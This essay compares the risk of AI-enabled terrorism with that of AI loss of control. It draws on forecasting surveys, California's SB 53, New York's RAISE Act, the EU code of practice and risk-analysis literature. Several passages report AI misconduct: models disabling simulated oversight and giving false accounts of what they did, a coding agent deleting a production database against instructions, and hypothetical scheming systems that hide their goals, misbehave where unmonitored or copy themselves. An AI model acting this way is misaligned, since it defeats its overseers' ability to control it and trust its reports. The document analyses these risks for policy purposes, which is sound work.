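The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so 0.12 and 20 percent don't represent superforecasters or experts at large. The gap of more than 150-fold still shows how much an estimate for AI catastrophe can depend on the choice of advisers. In the institute's 2025 study of biological risk, by contrast, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, so a government can be more confident that its estimate for that kind of epidemic doesn't just reflect whom it asked. It can't be as confident about extinction from a pathogen, because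 the 2022 groups' estimates differed a hundredfold.

### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel forecast the risk of a fairly small disaster and of an enormous one. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

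The smaller disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035. That implies a chance of roughly 31 percent by 2035 for experts and 35 percent for superforecasters.

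Superforecasters do worry about AI. At this threshold they were more worried than the experts, and their doubts in the earlier studies were about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, rather than from terrorism or a rogue system. Military systems came next, and deliberate human weaponization of AI was in a lower tier, with transport accidents. The low ranking of weaponization doesn't mean that forecasters dismissed misuse, because people also launch cyberattacks. Similarly, not every infrastructure error would count as loss of control. The death and damage thresholds also favor different causes. One train crash could kill 50 people, but a single attack costing $100 billion would do almost five times the damage that cybercrime victims reported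 to the FBI in all of 2025.

To define an enormous disaster, the institute reused the 2022 threshold for a catastrophe. It asked for forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
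|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress adds risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Even the figure for rapid progress is a little below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. AI has advanced much faster since then than those experts expected, so the difference probably has more to do with who answered. The 2022 tournament recruited partly from people who study existential risk, while the panel draws on a wider range of professions. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, a staff member said the institute usually runs its work on risk as separate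 projects so that it can bring in people who know the particular danger well. The panel is a better guide to the views of people who follow AI than to those of specialists in pandemics or AI control.

The 10 percent is not an estimate for loss of control. The institute describes the event both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related", and the second phrase, like "AI-caused" in the survey of practitioners, could easily cover misuse by terrorists. Some panelists clearly read it broadly. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. On that reading, the 10 percent includes wars and pandemics in which AI played a part, as well as loss of control.

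## Laws and official reports that group the two together

Lawmakers have to decide what companies must do about each danger, but they can do so without ranking the two. California's SB 53 puts AI help with weapons and loss of control under one definition of catastrophic risk, with the same threshold for both.

### California's definition

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train "frontier models", defined as those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it places the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had earlier vetoed a 2024 bill that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law.

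The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also do at least one of the following:

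- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

Help with weapons is the closest of these to AI-enabled terrorism, and evading control is a form of loss of control. Unsupervised crime could be either, because the definition applies whether or not a person told the model to commit the crime.

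The table shows the definition applied to six invented cases, two of each kind. In all six, a frontier model contributes materially to the harm and its developer could have foreseen the risk.

| Invented case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sect releases a virus that it made with a model's expert help, killing 60 people | Yes | Expert-level help with a biological weapon |
| A group plans a truck bombing with the same model and kills 200 people | Probably not | The bomb is conventional and people carry out the attack |
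| An unsupervised AI agent tricks a bank's customers out of $2 billion | Yes | It would be theft if a human did it |
| Hackers direct a model step by step in a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not | People supervise the attack |
| A model escapes its developer and shuts down a hospital network, killing 60 patients | Yes | The model evades control |
| Over ten years, a government hands so many decisions to AI that it can't take them back | No | There is no single incident |

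Most terrorism falls outside the definition, since terrorists mainly use guns and bombs. Gradual loss of control, which more than a third of the security practitioners put among their top three threats, also falls outside it. In the cases of the bombers and the hackers, the model probably did not evade its developer's control. This is uncertain because the attackers might have tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. A lawyer could then argue that the model had evaded its developer's control, although it would be more natural to say that the attackers had.

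Even the sect's virus might not count if the model only repeated information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### What California requires companies to report

Large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to an analysis of an earlier draft for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these plans. The final law also doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". A company could probably comply while focusing mostly on weapons or mostly on loss of control, as long as it described its approach and kept to it.

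The threshold changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The draft set it at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the same analysis.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A loss of control counts if it causes any death or bodily injury, but help with a weapon apparently counts only if the harm reaches the catastrophic level. If terrorists made a nerve agent with a model's expert help, killed ten people and seriously injured 20, the developer would apparently have no duty to report it, though it would have to report a loss of control that led to one person breaking an arm.

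This difference is defensible because the police will hear about a nerve agent attack anyway, while the developer may be the only one who knows that a model is out of control. The law also requires companies to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, even when nobody is hurt, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It has no matching rule for a plotter who gets a model's help with a virus and is arrested before releasing it.

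According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Under the narrower definitions, Anthropic probably didn't have to report the break-ins it publicly disclosed in 2026, which involved no known injuries or concealment and far less than $1 billion in damage.

Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymized summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. These could become the first official record of how often companies lose control of their models, but they may omit many near misses, which have provided most of the real-world evidence so far.

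SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" in its reporting rules but doesn't define it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's rules define the term completely enough for consistent oversight. If an AI agent ignores an instruction and someone gets hurt, one company might report a loss of control while another might call it an ordinary malfunction.

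### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first took a different approach in a June 2025 bill. The bill would have stopped developers from releasing a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

Lawmakers later rewrote the RAISE Act, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban on releasing models. It defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same three kinds of conduct. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds that the computing power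 and revenue thresholds also match. Because New York adopted California's wording, the match isn't independent evidence that 50 casualties is the right threshold for either danger.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets tighter deadlines than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe so. Large developers that fail to report, or that break their own published plans, face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The plans must describe "in detail" how a company handles catastrophic risks, while California's law doesn't include the phrase "in detail". But New York copied California's list of reportable incidents, so a nerve agent attack that killed ten people would probably go unreported there as well.

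### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, lists the two dangers separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four "specified" risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

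The weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by anyone, as well as accidents. Loss of control means people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Neither definition specifies a number of deaths.

Stix and colleagues point out that loss of control, as the code defines it, has arguably already happened. They cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. The case fits the code's definition because the users could not reliably direct the agent. It does not fit the definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. In California, the developer would not have had to report the incident unless someone was hurt or the damage was enormous.

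Companies put each specified risk through the same steps. They write scenarios for how the harm could happen, gather outside information, test the model, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. Then they compare the results with risk tiers they set themselves. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what a model can do, and there must be at least one that the current model has not reached. Companies may use a different kind of criterion for other risks if tiers don't suit, but not for the four specified risks, so no company can exempt loss of control on the grounds that it is too speculative to measure.

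Both risks go through the same process, but the tests can differ. A company might set a weapons tier at the point where a model helps beginners complete laboratory tasks they couldn't complete with the internet alone, and test for this in a trial with volunteers. It might set a loss-of-control tier at the point where a model can copy itself to outside computers without help, and test for that on a sealed network. In both cases, testers must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

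If a risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The California and New York laws, by contrast, let the company decide whether to release a model.

### Unknown probabilities under the code

A company that doesn't know the probability of a harm must still estimate it, but may do so in words. The code's examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a table entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. Percentages and sums in euros are also acceptable.

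The code also requires a safety margin, whose size must account for abilities that tests may miss, possible inaccuracy in similar past assessments, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. Companies that sign the code accept the precautionary principle for risks on which the data are too poor for a full assessment, so poor data call for more caution and don't excuse a company from assessing the risk. They also agree to consider where AI development is heading. They must estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier that any has reached so far, and explain their assumptions.

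Grouping the two risks together doesn't show which is greater. A company could rate both weapons and loss of control as "moderate" and mean a 1 percent chance of disaster for one and 10 percent for the other.

The code requires each company to decide whether each separate risk from its model is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is acceptable. Judging the overall risk means combining the two dangers, and the code doesn't explain how to do this. Two independent risks of 1 percent give a total risk of just under 2 percent, but two risks rated "moderate" can't be combined by a similar calculation.

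### Malicious use and malfunctions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places the two dangers under different headings. It lists biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, with fraud, manipulation and cyberattacks, and loss of control under malfunctions, with chatbots that make up facts. It discusses gradual loss of control partly under a third heading, systemic risks. The report makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

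| | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from tests | One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures | Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and gave false accounts of what they had done |
| Main gap | How much such knowledge helps someone who still needs equipment and materials | Whether such behavior would grow into a severe loss of control |
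| Disagreement among experts | How much AI helps, and whether it mainly helps novices or people with expertise | Whether severe loss of control is plausible at all |
| Probability of a catastrophe | None given | None given |

Experts disagree more deeply about loss of control than about weapons. Some argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Others consider human extinction plausible. The report attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. On weapons, experts broadly accept that AI can supply relevant information but disagree about how much difference it makes.

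The evidence on weapons is also mixed. Earlier studies found that AI gave people little or no advantage over the internet alone, while a more recent one found that it helped substantially on tasks that stood in for acquiring a bioweapon. Researchers have to use substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic experiment could violate national security laws or weapons treaties. Governments also keep much of the relevant information secret, so some of the missing evidence on weapons may already exist. Nobody can yet run the decisive experiment on loss of control, because it would require systems more capable than today's.

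The report also covers specialized AI tools for biology, many of which are probably too small or narrow to count as frontier models under California law. One study it cites found that only 3 percent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source.

Governments commissioned these reports so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk. But the sections on the two dangers give no probability for either and don't rank them. The report describes the likelihood of loss of control as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) also assesses evidence separately from severity and finds that both differ between the main risks.

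The *International AI Safety Report* covers evidence only through the end of November 2025. Its judgment that long-term autonomous operation is "not yet feasible" already looks dated, since the models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents worked in runs of 10 to 34 hours.

### The case for and against a shared threshold

A shared threshold lets lawmakers who disagree about which danger is more likely still agree that a company should tell the authorities when its model has contributed to 60 deaths. The company also doesn't have to determine whether the user or the model was to blame before reporting, which can take longer than any reporting deadline. New York will give developers 72 hours to report, but Anthropic took until September 2026 to conclude that the break-ins it had disclosed in July involved misalignment.

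California and New York lose some of this simplicity by listing three kinds of conduct. If a model helped someone plan a bombing, its developer would still have to work out whether the incident fitted the list. A simpler rule would cover any incident above the threshold if a frontier model had materially contributed to it, but this would also produce more reports about crimes in which AI made little difference.

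The main objection to a shared threshold is that deaths are a poor warning sign for loss of control. Terrorists have attempted chemical and biological attacks for decades, so governments can learn about larger attacks from small ones. A severe loss of control might happen without a smaller deadly incident before it. The useful warnings may be events such as a model hiding its actions or copying itself, which can happen without hurting anyone.

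The two dangers also need different safeguards. Against people who intend harm, Chin recommends checking customers' identities, disrupting malicious use and protecting models from theft. For a sudden loss of control, the main measures come earlier, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For a gradual one, Chin's measures mostly concern how society adopts AI and supports the people it displaces. A company could be good at detecting users who plan a poisoning and still not know how to stop a model that evades its monitoring.

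These objections mostly concern what companies should do before anything goes wrong, so they are good reasons for separate tests and safeguards, as under the European code, but weaker reasons for separate reporting thresholds. The bigger problem with the American reporting rules is that most incidents count only if they cause physical harm or enormous damage. Under the European code, companies are already supposed to consider near misses when they identify risks. If California and New York required companies to report near misses, regulators would learn more about both dangers than they would from changing the number of deaths that triggers a report.

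## Whether they are the same kind of risk

Ranking AI-enabled terrorism against loss of control makes sense only if the two are similar enough to measure in the same way. They may not be, because terrorists react to defenses, terrorism has a history that loss of control lacks, the two can happen together, and both may result from the same pressures on companies and governments.

### Attackers who respond to defenses

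A terrorist might move to another city because the first one has reinforced its buildings, but an earthquake doesn't respond to defenses. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer-based assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Its analysts represented an attack as a tree of successive events, such as the choice of a target and the choice of an agent, and asked experts for the probability of each branch.

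In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that nobody should base decisions on the DHS assessment until the department had corrected its flaws. One fundamental flaw was that the analysts had treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The committee wrote that when an opponent watches the defenses and adjusts, the probability of a given choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

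Suppose a terrorist attack would kill 10,000 people in North Port or 8,000 in South Port, and experts think there is an 80 percent chance that the attackers will choose North Port. The government can guard North Port heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 2,000, or guard both ports lightly, which would halve the deaths at whichever one was attacked.

| Defense | Expected deaths if the chances stay at 80 and 20 percent | Deaths if the attackers see the defenses and pick the deadlier target |
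|---|---|---|
| None | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Guard North Port heavily | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| Guard both ports lightly | 4,800 | 5,000 |

Guarding both ports lightly saves more people than guarding only North Port, because attackers who notice the guards there will go to South Port. Guarding only North Port looks best if we assume the probability of an attack on each port is fixed.

Keeping the defenses secret doesn't solve the problem. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows this with another example. Attackers can choose plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. The defender's experts expect them to choose B. But if the attackers can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40 percent chance that they will learn it wouldn't and switch to A. If they can research both plans,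 they might find that neither would work and call off the attack. The probability that they try plan A is 0, 30 or 40 percent, depending on what they can learn.

In this example, a successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. Preparing heavily against one plan would save 900,000 of them if the attackers used that plan, and preparing lightly against both would save 800,000 whichever plan they used. If the attackers can research only plan B, preparing only for B, the attack that looked most likely, saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing for both saves 576,000.

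*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five members of the committee, makes a weaker argument. It says that the department's method would have dismissed the September 11 attacks, because experts would have multiplied a small probability for the target by a small probability for the weapon. But almost any attack is improbable when an analyst describes it that precisely. The risk of some major attack is the sum of the risks from every combination of target and weapon, which can be large even if each of those risks is tiny.

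Responding to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) said that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's preferred models assumed terrorists would know which choices would do the most harm, when even the US government couldn't always predict that. The second point is a fair criticism of the last column in the table above, which describes a worst case. The first is less convincing because, although analysts can allow for existing defenses, a government also needs to know how attackers will respond to new ones. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that attackers often know things the defender's experts don't, and that experts can't give valid probabilities for choices that depend on that knowledge.

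Still, this matters more for deciding which port to guard than for comparing terrorism as a whole with loss of control. An attack that moves from North Port to South Port is still one attack. The overall risk changes only if defenses deter attackers, make them fail or push them toward a less deadly method. Forecasters can also state which defenses they assume, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked about epidemics with and without safeguards. Switching methods affects estimates for a single weapon more, because people who can't make a virus may turn to something else.

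### An AI system that adapts

A scheming AI system, one that hides its real goals from its testers, would create the same difficulty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systems that appear aligned during training and reveal different priorities once they are in use and capable enough. Such a system could misbehave only where it didn't expect monitoring. A developer who closed one gap in the monitoring might only shift the misbehavior to another.

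An AI system could also wait for a better chance to succeed. Brown and Cox point out that the chance of a successful attack depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose the chance of success changes every day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. An attacker who waits for at least a 50 percent chance will strike after two days on average and succeed 75 percent of the time. One who waits for at least a 90 percent chance will strike after ten days on average and succeed 95 percent of the time. A patient AI system might likewise behave well for years, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it was safe.

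The department's criticism of worst-case models would also be weaker. Terrorists probably can't work out which of many plans would kill the most people, but an AI system far better than humans at planning might be able to.

Loss of control through scheming is therefore more like terrorism than it first appears, and anyone estimating either risk has to consider how an opponent would respond. Other forms of loss of control have no opponent looking for weak points, as when a system misreads a sensor and shuts down a power grid, or a society slowly hands its decisions to machines. Chin avoids the term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

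Unlike counterterrorism officers, developers can also put copies of the same AI system through the same situation many times and change one detail at a time, as Anthropic did after the 2026 incidents. This works less well if the system can tell that it is being tested.

### The argument from precedent

Of the two risks, only terrorism has a record of past cases, so ranking them means comparing an estimate based partly on data with one based almost entirely on argument.

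Kempkey and colleagues treated terrorism and loss of control differently for this reason when they studied the effects of smaller wars. They thought breaking down loss of control as they had broken down terrorism would produce "false precision", so they asked only whether each route to disaster was plausible, whether smaller wars added anything to it that great-power wars didn't, and how serious the outcome would be.

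Like loss of control, AI-assisted terrorism on a mass scale has never happened. Terrorists have used pathogens only on a small scale, and even the September 11 attacks killed far fewer people than the 100,000 in the epidemic forecasts. Thirty years without a terrorist epidemic is good evidence against a rate as high as 10 percent a year. To choose between 1 percent and 0.1 percent, forecasters have to rely on arguments about who would try and how much AI would help them.

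The National Research Council found gaps in the data on bioterrorism long before chatbots became a concern. Its committee said the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had modeled the spread of disease in more detail than the data on any of the listed pathogens could support. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the results gave an illusion of precision. DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model, and that the 2006 assessment had used this kind of modeling for only the six contagious agents. Whoever was right about the model, there was too little data to settle how bad a biological attack would be, despite terrorism's long history.

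Precedents can also go out of date. The committee thought that a first biological attack would change every assumption and value in the assessment. A large improvement in AI could similarly affect estimates based on plotters who worked without it.

Laboratory tests and the 2026 incidents also provide some evidence about the early steps of loss of control, such as whether models will take actions that nobody authorized. For both dangers, there is some evidence about how a catastrophe might begin but very little about how it would go on to kill huge numbers of people.

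The risk of AI-enabled terrorism is somewhat easier to estimate than the risk of loss of control. Researchers can count science graduates and past plotters, and the difficulty of laboratory work and the motives for mass murder do not change completely from one year to the next. But the AI models that provide today's evidence about loss of control may be obsolete within a year or two, so estimates of that risk should have wider ranges.

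A wider range of estimates doesn't make a risk smaller. Suppose a government is confident that one danger has a 1 percent chance of happening, and thinks another is equally likely to have a 0.1 percent or a 10 percent chance. The average for the second is about 5 percent. Leaving the second danger off a list of risks for lack of data would treat its probability as zero, which no good evidence supports.

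### Overlap and double counting

A terrorist might deliberately release an AI system that nobody can control, and the resulting catastrophe would belong to both categories. If an escaped AI system killed people with an engineered virus, that would count only as loss of control under strict definitions. But a survey that lists dangers by weapon, as the 2022 tournament did, could also count it as an engineered pandemic, and MIT's "dangerous capabilities" category covers both terrorism and loss of control.

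Grey and Segerie add that misuse can lead to misalignment, for example if someone corrupts a model's training. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which didn't fit neatly into one category.

To see what overlap does to the figures, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures and sort them by cause of catastrophe.

| Cause of catastrophe | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled terrorism only | 25 |
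| Loss of control only | 30 |
| Both together | 15 |
| Neither | 930 |

Of the 1,000 futures, 40 (25 + 15), or 4 percent, contain a terrorism catastrophe, and 45, or 4.5 percent, contain a loss-of-control catastrophe. Adding the two percentages gives 8.5, but only 70 futures, or 7 percent, contain a catastrophe of either kind. The sum counts the 15 futures that contain both kinds twice, so subtracting the overlap once gives the correct total, 4 + 4.5 − 1.5 = 7 percent.

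The 4 and 4.5 percent figures alone don't determine the overlap between the two dangers. If the dangers were independent, both would occur in about two futures out of 1,000 (4 percent of 4.5 percent). The overlap is larger because one danger can cause the other, so forecasters have to estimate it separately.

Double counting distorts the total more than the ranking. Loss of control leads by five futures whether the shared cases count toward both dangers (45 to 40) or neither (30 to 25). The ranking becomes unreliable when people assign the shared cases to one side, because two experts who agree about all 1,000 futures can then rank the dangers in opposite orders. An expert who regards a terrorist's runaway AI system only as terrorism gets 40 for terrorism and 30 for loss of control. One who regards it only as loss of control gets 25 for terrorism and 45 for loss of control.

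The remedy is fairly simple. Whoever writes the survey can say where the shared cases belong, or make them a third option.

A subtler kind of double counting arises when several routes to disaster share a cause. Kempkey and colleagues warn that the spread of capable AI could drive many of the routes they studied, so analysts who assess each route separately may count the effect of that spread more than once. But when routes reinforce one another, separate assessments understate the combined danger. Kempkey and colleagues didn't try to calculate which error was larger.

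### Causes behind misuse and accidents

People often divide AI risks into misuse, where someone intends harm, and accidents, where a system does something nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm and away from what led up to it.

Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. A better vision system would not have removed their reasons for doing so. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

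Technology can also contribute to a disaster when nobody misuses it and it works as designed. Some historians believe that Europe's railways helped bring about the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize either quickly and completely or not at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural and compare them to the steepness of a slope before an avalanche, which may matter more than whatever triggered it.

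AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control could have a common cause. Suppose a company that fears losing to a rival releases a model after half the planned safety tests. One customer uses it to make a nerve agent. Elsewhere, the same model disables its monitoring and copies itself to outside computers. The rushed release made both events possible, even if experts disagree about which was worse. Replacing the manager who approved it might not help if the next manager faced the same competition.

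People disagree even about what counts as an accident. In a discussion of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed unintended catastrophes caused by negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the term "structural" suggested that no particular person or organization was at fault.

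Terrorism and loss of control can still be ranked against each other, because structural causes contribute to both rather than being a third danger. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that a separate category for risks in which such causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. Almost every disaster has both an immediate cause and structural ones. Ranking the immediate causes is still useful for deciding, for example, whether to spend more on screening orders for synthetic genetic material or on monitoring AI agents. It is less useful for deciding whether to stop companies from gaining an advantage by skipping tests, because doing so would reduce both dangers, whichever is larger.

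### Catastrophes that build up gradually

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks, a distinction that makes ranking harder. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

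Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Private laboratories with little expertise are using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too distrustful and overstretched to stop.

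Bioterrorism could contribute to a societal collapse in which no superintelligent system takes over, and it would be very hard to say how much of that catastrophe to attribute to terrorists. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI badly weakens a society's institutions, and a 20 percent chance that terrorists then carry out a major attack. If the society collapses only when both happen, the chance of collapse is 2 percent. Keeping institutions strong would eliminate that entire risk, and so would stopping the attack, so any division of the 2 percent between the two causes would be arbitrary.

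How much this matters depends on how likely such a collapse is, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the way Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a crisis can spread, but the world's economies started working again, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

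Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it makes the account more realistic and helps governments identify what to monitor. That may be true, but regulators would need to know which warning signs matter, and the paper leaves that question to future research and simulations.

The distinction also affects which institutions a government needs. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the international rules on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A government that ranked only sudden attacks and sudden takeovers could fail to set up such a network.

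Even so, a government can rank the risks by comparing preventive measures instead of causes. In the example of the weakened society, it can't say whether bad institutions or terrorists account for more of the 2 percent, but it can still ask which would be cheaper to prevent.

### One budget for both

A government that spends $90 million on preventing AI-assisted attacks and $10 million on keeping AI under control has in effect compared the two dangers. Parnell and colleagues make a similar point about terrorism, arguing that no country can fully protect every community against every threat, so it has to identify the greatest risks and the most efficient ways to reduce them.

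The National Research Council's committee rejected the Department of Homeland Security's method but still wanted the department to compare all terrorist threats on a common scale of consequences. The committee wanted this even though it described chemical and radioactive threats as "qualitatively different" from biological ones.

Officials who must divide a budget between the two dangers have good reason to ask the same questions about both, including how much an extra million dollars would reduce each one. But having to decide, even urgently, doesn't make the answers more reliable or give officials better evidence about scheming AI.

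The largest risk should not necessarily get the most money. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) warns that risk scores calculated with this formula can be a poor guide to spending. Suppose that two disasters would be equally bad, and that $10 million would lower the chance of one from 5 to 4.9 percent or the chance of the other from 2 to 1.5 percent. Spending the money on the smaller risk would do five times as much good.

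A ranking also doesn't show how large the risks are. DHS reported the risk from each biological agent only as a share of the total, and the committee objected that decision-makers need some sense of the risks' actual size. DHS answered that White House officials had asked for relative risks. Relative risks may be enough to divide a fixed biodefense budget, but they can't show whether the budget should be larger. Similarly, knowing that loss of control is twice as likely as a terrorist catastrophe wouldn't show whether money should go to preventing either one rather than to hospitals.

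When probabilities are this uncertain, Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of probabilities that fits the evidence and choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In the example of the two ports, that meant guarding both lightly. For AI, it would often mean spending something on each danger, even if most experts agreed on which was greater. One drawback is that the most alarming estimate anyone considers possible can determine the decision.

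## Whether their sizes can be compared

Most surveys ask how likely a danger is to cross a catastrophe threshold, and the answers don't show how far past it the harm would go. To use invented figures, two risks could each have a 12 percent chance of killing more than a million people but differ greatly in how many they would kill.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 1 million deaths | 12% | 12% |
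| Deaths if it happens | 3 million | 3 million nine times in ten, 8 billion once in ten |
| Expected deaths | 360,000 | About 96 million |

Expected deaths are the sum of each possible toll multiplied by its probability. For risk B, that is 12 percent of (0.9 × 3 million + 0.1 × 8 billion). A survey with a million-death threshold would show the two risks as equal, although B's expected toll is more than 250 times A's. Nearly all of the difference comes from B's 1.2 percent chance of killing everyone.

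The top level of the MIT severity scale covers everything from a million deaths to human extinction, so it doesn't distinguish between catastrophes of very different sizes. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard, ISO 31000, that advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Their data can't be used to rank the worst outcomes this way, because the panelists didn't say how much worse than a million deaths they expected a catastrophe to be.

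Superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI a 2.13 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction. They gave engineered pathogens 0.8 and 0.01 percent. If extinction means 8 billion deaths and any lesser catastrophe means 800 million, a rough minimum estimate of the expected death toll is 44 million for AI and 7 million for pathogens. The toll for AI is about six times as high, while its chance of causing a catastrophe is less than three times as high.

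### Putting time on one scale

A yearly probability also looks smaller than a five-year one for the same danger. If an event has probability p each year, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one event in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Estimate | As the experts gave it | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, baseline | 0.3% a year | 1.5% |
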